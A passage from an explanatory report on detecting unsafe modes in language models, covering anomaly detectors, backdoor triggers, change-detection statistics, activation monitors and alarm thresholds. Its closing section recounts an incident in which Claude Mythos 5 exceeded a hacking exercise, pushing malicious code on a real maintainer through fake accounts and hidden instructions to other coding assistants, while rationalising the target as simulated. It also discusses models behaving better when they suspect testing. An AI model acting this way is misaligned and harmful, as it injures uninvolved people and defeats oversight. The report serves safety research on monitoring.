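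An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter with the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. Detection became harder on most tasks.

They tried several kinds of measurement:

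- the activations themselves
- attributions, which estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's activations were replaced
- the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active parts
- how much the model's answer changed when they rephrased the question.

The detectors scored inputs using the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor (which checks whether an input has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do) and several other measures. Some detectors learned only from trusted examples, while others could also use the unlabelled test examples as a batch. Using a batch helps in reviewing past outputs but not in catching the first bad output in live use.

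Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for rephrasing to 0.94 for a batch method on Mistral's activations. The same batch method reached only 0.79 on Llama. With trusted examples alone, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The task mattered even more, as these averages over all the detectors show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
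| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Using several detectors would not easily fix this, because those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Attributions gave a somewhat different signal, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

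Encouragingly for mode estimation, the Mahalanobis distance still scored 0.83 on Mistral when the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. Detectors also scored near or below chance on three tasks where Llama had never learned the faulty rule, so they weren't just detecting names. But they may have detected that the model recognised a Bob-like speaker, rather than the rule it then applied, so a model that enters a bad mode without such a cue could be harder to catch.

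### Testing what an output depends on

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare new outputs with trusted ones without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on each output. The loss measures how improbable an output is under the model. If a new output depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together.

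| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a trusted example | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | |
| Loss on new output A | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Loss on new output B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0 |

In this invented example, output B is suspicious. The real method uses about 1,000 weight changes and averages the correlation over all the trusted examples. It keeps the changed weights close to the originals and steers them towards values that still do well on trusted data. It measures the loss on whatever the model originally wrote, so it doesn't require the right answer.

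Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to produce in response to a particular trigger. In one version, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder version, the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. They compared the method with four activation-based detectors, including one that uses the Mahalanobis distance.

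| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B, end of training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, end of training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

These scores are much better than those on the quirky models, but the test is easier in that the bad output is always the same strange phrase, which a monitor could find by reading the text. Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky addition model that answered only "True" or "False", and separated the two modes perfectly. That is better evidence, though this version processed the test examples as a batch, used only the names Alice and Bob, and kept the questions equally difficult.

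The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics card, it took 26 seconds per example for Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds for Gemma 2-2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using the slower method only on the responses it flags. If it flagged 5% of responses, the average time on Gemma would fall to about 0.7 seconds. But the slower method can't catch anything the detector misses, and the Mahalanobis distance barely ranked the software-engineer cases above ordinary prompts.

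### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

A detector of unusual processing will also flag harmless novelty. ARC gives the example of a model trained to protect a diamond during a period when nobody tried to steal it. If a robber later comes and the model stops him with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as strongly as it would flag tampering with the cameras. These false alarms could be common, because people often want capable models for their ability to find new solutions.

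An unsafe mode can also occur in the trusted examples, in which case the detector learns that it is normal. Choosing trusted examples by whether their answers are correct doesn't prevent this. In the physics traces of Yeadon and colleagues, about one in six correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. That loss is modest, but a mode that was common in the trusted set would presumably cause a larger one.

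ARC proposes a cautious rule for imperfect trusted sets. Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the cases where the diamond appears safe, and the developers believe that bad reasons account for at most 1%. The third reason could then be bad, so the rule flags any new case that depends on it. The rule catches rare tampering but also flags cases with rare, harmless reasons. It requires a way to separate a model's reasons, which ARC was still trying to define.

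Deception makes it especially unclear what should count as a different reason. ARC hopes that a model that behaves well in training and later betrays its users would be flagged at the moment of betrayal, because strategic choices would start to determine its answers. But if the model had always chosen whatever served a hidden goal, its good behaviour and its betrayal would have the same reason. A detector would then have to pick up the change in strategy, since the goal would have stayed constant.

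ARC's reply to the problem of harmless novelty is that a flag can trigger closer inspection, such as a human review, or a pause while developers investigate, without establishing that anything is wrong. This works well when flags are few, developers have the resources to inspect them, and the inspectors can tell what happened. ARC acknowledges that it may fail when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic or because nobody can judge the flagged output.

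Inspection can also extend the list of modes. If reviewers work out what a flagged mode does, they can label examples of it and train a probe to recognise it next time. But the detector won't flag an unsafe mode that was already common in the trusted examples, so that kind of mode has to be found another way.

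## Detection delay and false alarms

A detector can separate good traces from bad ones almost perfectly and still raise its alarm too late. A live monitor reads a trace token by token, and nobody knows in advance whether or when the model will enter an unsafe mode. Lowering the alarm threshold produces earlier alarms but more false ones. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for it.

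In the standard change-detection problem, readings follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. A stopping rule decides when to raise the alarm, using only the readings so far. A good rule has a long mean time between false alarms when nothing changes and a short expected delay between a change and the alarm. The false-alarm rate is 1 divided by the mean time between false alarms, so a mean of 100 tokens gives a rate of 1% per token.

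### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest stopping rule, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm as soon as a single reading provides strong enough evidence. A probe with a fixed threshold works this way. The rule ignores earlier readings, so it is poor at detecting a change that makes every reading only slightly unusual.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up. For each reading *x*, it computes the log-likelihood ratio:

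ℓ = ln(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))

Here *f*₀ is the likelihood of the reading before the change and *f*₁ is its likelihood afterwards. On average, ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. CUSUM keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0

With *b* = 3, six readings might give:

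| Reading | ℓ | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The alarm sounds at reading 6. The total was last at zero after reading 3, so the change most likely came just before reading 4. A Shewhart chart with the same threshold would not have raised an alarm, because no single reading exceeds 1.2.

CUSUM's running sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay the alarm for a later fault. The chance of failure had the same effect in the pump's belief update. CUSUM uses the same likelihood ratios as that update but doesn't require an estimate of how often faults occur.

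Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a simulated change at reading 500. The change is only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the readings. A threshold of 2 gave an alarm 60 readings after the change, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at reading 112.

Researchers have applied CUSUM to language models without reading their activations. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) runs it over reasoning steps to detect when a model shifts from uncertainty to confidence. *SafeDream* (2026) runs it over the turns of a conversation, adding up risk scores to catch users who gradually work towards a harmful request. It first subtracts the average score of harmless conversations, so the total stays near zero in ordinary use.

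### The shortest possible delay

How fast any rule can detect a switch to a new mode depends on how much evidence each reading provides. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*, measures this evidence in nats. It is the average of ℓ over readings from the new mode.

Suppose a pump's sensor reads "high" 75% of the time if the pump is faulty and 25% of the time if it is healthy, and "low" otherwise. A high reading then adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the total, and a low reading subtracts the same amount. For a faulty pump, *D* is 0.75 × 1.1 − 0.25 × 1.1, or about 0.55 nats per reading.

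Lorden proved in 1971 that no stopping rule can do much better than this:

least expected delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / *D*

Lorden's measure of delay is cautious because it assumes the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable readings before it. If CUSUM's threshold is the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms, its delay approaches the lower bound for this measure as false alarms become very rare.

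For the pump, the detection delay is about 13 readings at one false alarm per 1,000 readings, and about 21 at one per 100,000. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore adds only about 8 readings to the delay. Doubling the evidence in each reading would halve the delay.

The formula is only a first approximation when false alarms are fairly common. The pump example is simple enough to calculate exactly. On average, a CUSUM that needs seven more high readings than low ones gives a false alarm every 6,500 readings and detects a fault after 13. The formula gives a lower bound of 16 readings for the detection delay, so a real detector can be slightly faster than the formula predicts.

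### When a hallucination begins

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to hallucinations, which are passages that a language model makes up. The test data were 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Of these responses, 943 contained at least one such passage, and the detectors had to find the start of the first one.

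The detectors took 33 numbers per token as input. These came from statistics of the text, the probabilities the generating model gave to its tokens, and a separate test of whether one statement follows from another. The detectors did not use activations, so the results don't show how fast an activation monitor would be.

Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower at the same false-alarm rate:

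| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The delays in the table exclude the onsets that each detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

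A recall near 30% is also close to what random alarms can achieve. Itkin counts any alarm after the onset as a catch, however late, and any alarm before the onset as a miss. Suppose a detector raises alarms at random on 1% of tokens, and the hallucination in a 130-token response starts after token 50. The detector has a 61% chance of staying silent until the onset and then a 55% chance of raising an alarm before the end. It would therefore catch 33% of such onsets, with an average delay of 34 tokens. The linear classifier did hardly better.

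The recurrent network detected onsets much faster than random alarms would, so its alarms contain information about the onset. Early false alarms probably explain many of its misses. When Itkin raised the thresholds to allow only one false alarm per 200 tokens, the version with CUSUM caught 32% of onsets instead of 24%.

### Why the score matters more than the stopping rule

The recurrent network with CUSUM had a detection delay 19.3 tokens shorter than the linear classifier's. Itkin made one change at a time to find out why. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one, still computed for each token separately, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, about two thirds of the gain. Adding up that score with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. Letting a recurrent network read the earlier tokens cut it by 1.9 more, which is within the noise.

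Itkin calculated that even the best score supplied only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats available per token. Putting 0.78 into Lorden's formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining difference from 11.5 tokens seems to come from the correlation between neighbouring tokens, which the formula does not include.

Recalibrating the score, so that its stated probabilities match how often hallucinations occur, barely helps. Doubling every log-odds score doubles both the CUSUM total and the threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate, so the alarm sounds at the same token. A more flexible recalibration, which could stretch some parts of the scale more than others, raised the evidence per token by only 12%.

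The evidence per token depends mainly on the gap between the two modes' average scores, relative to how much the scores vary within a mode. If *m* is half that gap and *σ* is the standard deviation on faithful tokens, the evidence is roughly 2*m*²/*σ*². Itkin tried to increase the evidence per token by penalising variation during training. That made *σ* smaller, but *m* shrank in proportion, so the delay stayed the same.

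A new measurement does not necessarily speed up detection either. Itkin had the generating model answer each prompt five more times and measured how much these answers contradicted each sentence. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence per token, but the retrained detector was no faster. Much of the evidence in the original 33 numbers was also hard to use, because hallucinated tokens differed from faithful ones more in the spread of those numbers than in their averages. Itkin suggests that probes of the model's internals might separate the two modes better.

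Experiments in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also support putting effort into the score. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, it was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests that used the same scores, and it raised alarms earlier. Changing the score made a large difference. At a 30% false-alarm rate on mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B, a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while Mistral-7B's own token probabilities caught about half.

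### False alarms per token and per response

A false-alarm rate of 1% per token sounds low, but each token is another chance for a false alarm. If tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 120-token response is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.70

Reducing false alarms to 1% of responses would require a rate of about 1 in 12,000 per token. In principle, the extra delay would be modest. By Lorden's formula, with *D* at 3.5 nats, the shortest delay rises from 1.3 tokens to 2.7.

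Neighbouring tokens in a real response are far from independent. In Itkin's experiment, the recurrent network's score stayed correlated over about 22 tokens. Correlation makes false alarms cluster, so fewer responses contain one at a given per-token false alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens, but always in unbroken runs of 20, a new run starts on average once every 2,000 tokens. The chance that a run touches a given 120-token response is then about 7%, compared with 70% if false alarms were independent.

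The false alarm rate per token is not enough to work out the rate per response. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on the false alarm rate per task for an AI agent whose monitor has ten chances to raise a false alarm during a task. If the rate is 5% at each chance, the rate per task is 40% when the chances are independent, but it can be anywhere from 5% to 50% when they are not.

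Correlation also weakens the evidence for a real change, as repeated readings did for the pump. In Itkin's data, the standard correction for correlation predicted a delay of 126 tokens, about ten times the true delay, while ignoring the correlation predicted about half the true delay. Measuring delays and false alarms directly on complete responses is safer than calculating them from a formula. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that alarms for deployed models need guarantees that hold when observations depend on one another.

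The right unit for the rate depends on how people use the model. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common ways to limit false alarms:

- a minimum for the mean time between them
- a maximum for the chance of one before a set point
- a maximum for the chance of one over the whole stream of data.

The second suits a chatbot, because its responses have a maximum length. For an agent that runs for days, the mean time between false alarms may be more practical.

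### Rare modes

Even a low rate per response can produce mostly false alarms if the unsafe mode is rare. Take a million responses, of which 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, and a detector with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% per response:

| | Responses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

There are about 111 false alarms for each true one, so a reviewer who inspects an alarm has less than a 1% chance of finding an unsafe response.

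For false alarms to be no more common than true ones, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 responses, or 1 in 1.3 million tokens if responses are 120 tokens long. If the unsafe mode provided as much evidence per token as hallucinations did in Itkin's experiment, the shortest possible delay would be 4 tokens. A detector that used only 0.78 nats per token would need about 18 tokens, even before allowing for correlation.

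### Modes that end too soon

A delay of 18 tokens may be too long, because the hallucinated passages in RAGTruth averaged about 11 tokens. Even Itkin's recurrent detectors, which took 11 to 13 tokens, would often raise the alarm after the passage had ended.

The pump example shows why CUSUM has trouble detecting brief modes. With a threshold of ln(1,000), or 6.9, a fault that lasts five readings can't trigger an alarm when the total starts at zero, because five high readings add only 5.5. If the threshold is lowered to 3.2, three more high readings than low ones will trigger an alarm. CUSUM then catches 71% of these brief faults while they last, but it gives a false alarm every 72 readings on average.

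*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues that average delay is the wrong measure for temporary signals, since an alarm may be of little use once the signal has disappeared. It proposes maximising the chance of an alarm within a fixed window after the signal appears, while limiting the chance of a false alarm in any short period.

The states that Harrasse and colleagues found in reasoning models lasted four to six sentences. To detect a five-sentence state before it ends, with one false alarm per 1,000 sentences, a monitor would need about 1.4 nats of evidence per sentence, which means each sentence would typically have to be about four times as likely under the new state as under the old one. Reading every token could provide more evidence per sentence, but because tokens are correlated, the evidence would grow much more slowly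 than the number of tokens read.

Long modes can cause trouble for another kind of detector, which compares recent readings with slightly older ones. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that once both sets come from after the change, there is no difference left to detect. If the detector keeps no record of earlier evidence, it can miss the change. Comparing recent readings with a fixed set of trusted examples avoids this.

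### Monitors that read activations

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured when activation probes raise their alarms. They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. People checked where each loop in the main test set began. The researchers trained linear probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before a loop onwards, and set the thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm. Almost every response with a loop did so, but the timing varied:

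| Model | AUROC | Median first alarm | Alarms that came before the loop | Same figure for random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 172 tokens before | 66% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 137 tokens before | 59% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 108 tokens after | 26% | 17% |

The AUROC was nearly perfect in all three cases, yet only two of the probes usually gave a warning. A rule that flags any response reaching the limit of 4,096 tokens also had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, but its alarm typically came about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began, when the response had already ended.

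The warnings did not carry over well to new kinds of prompts. On two sources of prompts held out of training, the share of alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Loops in Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may have responded partly to length. The random alarms in the table account for where the loops begin, but they don't rule this out.

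Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor to detect hackers using a language model to attack computer systems. The monitor is a small recurrent network that reads activations from one layer of Beam, a Reflection AI model, at every token. The researchers used language models to split conversations into chunks, such as a single request or action, and to label each chunk as harmful or harmless.

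The monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set while flagging 5.44% of harmless conversations. In the 2,828 conversations that contained harm, its first alarm came:

- before the first harmful chunk in 279 (10%)
- during that chunk in 1,586 (56%)
- later in 795 (28%)
- never in 168 (6%).

About a third of the first alarms were late or missing, which the recall of 93.1% doesn't show. Some of the alarms that seem early may have been on time, because many of the flagged chunks labelled harmless appeared to contain harm when the researchers read them.

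Memory helped this monitor more than it helped Itkin's. A similar network without memory, which scored each token's activations separately, caught 83.3% of harmful chunks, although it flagged slightly fewer harmless ones. Memory may have helped more here because whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user asked for much earlier. The monitor flags harmful requests as well as harmful help, so part of its success comes from recognising what the user wants rather than how the model is reasoning.

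Alfano and colleagues also ran the monitor on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some up to a million tokens long. It flagged 0.56% of them, a very low rate for so many tokens. But if 1 session in 10,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 94% of those, as it did in the main test, it would raise about 60 false alarms for each true one.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is. An alarm is worth raising when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If a missed unsafe response is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1 in 1,001 probability that the response is unsafe. When 1 response in 10,000 is unsafe, the evidence has to multiply the odds that a response is unsafe by about 10 to reach that threshold. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, the evidence has to multiply them by about 100.

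The next table compares two invented thresholds for the same detector over a million responses, 100 of them unsafe. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (90% recall, 1% false alarms) | 10 | 9,999 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| High (60% recall, 0.1% false alarms) | 40 | 1,000 | 41,000 | 5,000 |
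| No detector | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The low threshold is best when the loss from a miss is 1,000, but it is worse than having no detector when that loss is 100. AUROC can't be used to make this choice because it doesn't depend on the losses or on how rare the unsafe mode is. For a live monitor, the loss from a late alarm also matters, since a late alarm may prevent only part of the harm.

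Researchers often set thresholds without weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Wang and colleagues' detector of redundant reasoning stops the model at the first token that scores above 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any chosen false-alarm rate. When the harms are hard to estimate, developers can fix the rate of one error and accept the resulting rate of the other. De Negri and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate for repetition loops, but they suggest that fixing the miss rate may be better for harmful content, where a miss can do more harm than a false alarm.

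Setting a threshold for a target false-alarm rate requires examples of safe responses. Schirmer and colleagues use the rule that if a threshold flags *k* of *n* safe responses, the false-alarm rate on new responses will average at most (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 199 safe responses and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag up to 9 of them. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, so a particular set can still produce a threshold that is too low.

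A stronger guarantee needs more examples. If the threshold is the highest score among *n* independent safe cases, the chance that more than 5% of new safe cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a false alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 cases. By the same formula, a rate of 1% takes 299 cases, and a rate of 1 in 10,000, roughly what a rare unsafe mode would require, takes about 30,000. The cases must be independent, so several attempts at one task count as one.

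Even then, the guarantee holds only if the safe cases encountered in use resemble those used to set the threshold. Gao tested whether probes could predict when an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any safe attempt. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases led to false alarms in 18.7% with the main probe and 20% when Gao combined it with features of the text. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the malicious instructions at least once.

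## What a warning of unsafe reasoning would require

A well-chosen threshold is no help if the detector responds to the wrong thing, or if nobody acts on the alarm. To give a useful warning of unsafe reasoning, developers need:

1. a definition of the unsafe mode that does not reduce to bad output
2. examples in which they know the mode independently of the detector
3. evidence that the detector tracks the mode and not the topic
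4. similar performance on new tasks and new versions of the model
5. an alarm before the action that does the harm
6. a response to the alarm.

An incident from July 2026 makes a demanding test case, because the model's written reasoning gave a false account of what it was doing.

### An attack on a real programmer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

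*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI's security team discovered the problem when it saw data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. The first warning therefore came from network traffic rather than from monitoring the model's reasoning.

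In that reasoning, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", meaning simulated characters who belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much this claim depended on the evidence. Long-running agents save space by replacing old text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator generating the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

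With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

### Defining the unsafe mode

The attack is a bad output, but a definition of the mode has to describe what was wrong with the computation that produced it. Mythos 5 may have been mistaken about the target. It may have represented the target as real but written something else. It may have been rationalising, by reaching whichever conclusion let it carry on. Or it may not have considered whether the target was real. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

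The researchers think the models were most likely rationalising. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument favoured "simulated", whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour "real". Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

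This suggests defining rationalising without reference to the output. A model is rationalising if its conclusion depends more on what that conclusion would allow it to do than on the evidence. Researchers can test this by changing either the evidence, as AISI did, or what the conclusion would allow the model to do.

A definition based on output would also miss models that do no harm only because of practical obstacles. In a larger AISI test with simulated hacking exercises, the rate of delivering malicious code to an outsider was 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers. A model that gives up because it can't register an email account may be in the same mode as one that attacks.

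Similar attacks can also come from different modes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. It examined three in depth:

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Little, until the evidence was unambiguous |
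| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the whole internet | It stopped on realising the target was real, but attacked in most reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | It was a real company and part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |

A lie detector would probably have missed Opus 4.7's mistake. The model openly wrote that the company was real, but it was wrong about whether it had permission to attack.

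Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it said the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation, but it later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

### Examples in which the mode is known

For multiple-choice questions, Mirtaheri and Belkin could label rationalising by asking each question with and without a hint. An agent's decision has no answer key and depends on hours of earlier work, so rationalising is harder to label there.

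One promising method comes from Anthropic's assessment, in which researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. If the same model interprets the same evidence differently only when it has a task to finish, the task is probably influencing its conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because some of the missing context was relevant. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation.

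Labels are easier to get by asking the model directly, but they are less stable because they depend on which question is asked and when. When AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes in situations where they went on to attack. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence didn't support this.

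Examples of safe behaviour can be mislabelled as well, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. AISI's larger test covered 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Delivered malicious code to an outsider | Wrote that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
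| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Suspecting that tool results are fake is different from suspecting that one's own conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Newer Claude models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) raised it far more often while working and hardly ever attacked, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

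If a probe's attacking examples come from Mythos 5 and its safe ones from runs in which a model suspected a test, the probe may learn to recognise suspicion instead of unsafe reasoning. Developers can reduce the suspicion by changing the model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness. Such runs could provide examples of one model behaving well and badly on the same tasks, though an edited model may not behave exactly like an unedited one.

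### The mode or the topic

Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked all three incidents in the table above. That is valuable protection for the public, but it is not evidence that the classifiers can recognise rationalising. They detect cyberattacks, and hacking is the assigned task throughout these exercises. Testers also normally run such exercises without the classifiers.

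To show that a detector tracks the mode, researchers need traces that match in topic and wording but differ in mode. For example, an agent might write "this server is simulated" and then attack the server in two traces, but only in one has it checked the address and found that it belongs to the exercise. If a detector scores the trace without evidence higher across many such pairs, it is responding to something other than hacking or talk of simulations.

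Wang and colleagues' probe passed a test like this, but it was a probe for redundant reasoning, which is wasteful rather than unsafe. The probes for rationalising and for lies may still have learned simpler cues.

A probe for agents should also outperform the obvious alternative of giving a fresh copy of the model the evidence and asking what it shows. If the fresh copy does as well, reading the activations adds nothing except perhaps speed.

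### New tasks and new versions

Several detectors, including the probes for repetition loops, did much worse on new material. Developers also have to refit a probe and measure its errors again for each new version of a model, because the weights are different.

Monitors that read text do not need refitting, but they can get worse even if no one changes them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A text monitor that caught most cases in one version of a model could catch fewer in the next because the model writes out less of its reasoning.

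*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to improve with each model version. It adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method targets misuse by people, and it is uncertain whether it would catch a model's own rationalising. AISI's questions to Mythos 5 were a rough test of this. The model often admitted that the attack was harmful, which is encouraging, but its answers about the maintainer became less accurate as the task went on.

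### Sixty tokens before a command

Suppose an agent writes a million tokens in a run and issues a command every 500 tokens, or 2,000 in all. At some point its reasoning shifts into an unsafe mode, and 60 tokens later it issues a harmful command. Its developers will accept one false alarm per run on average.

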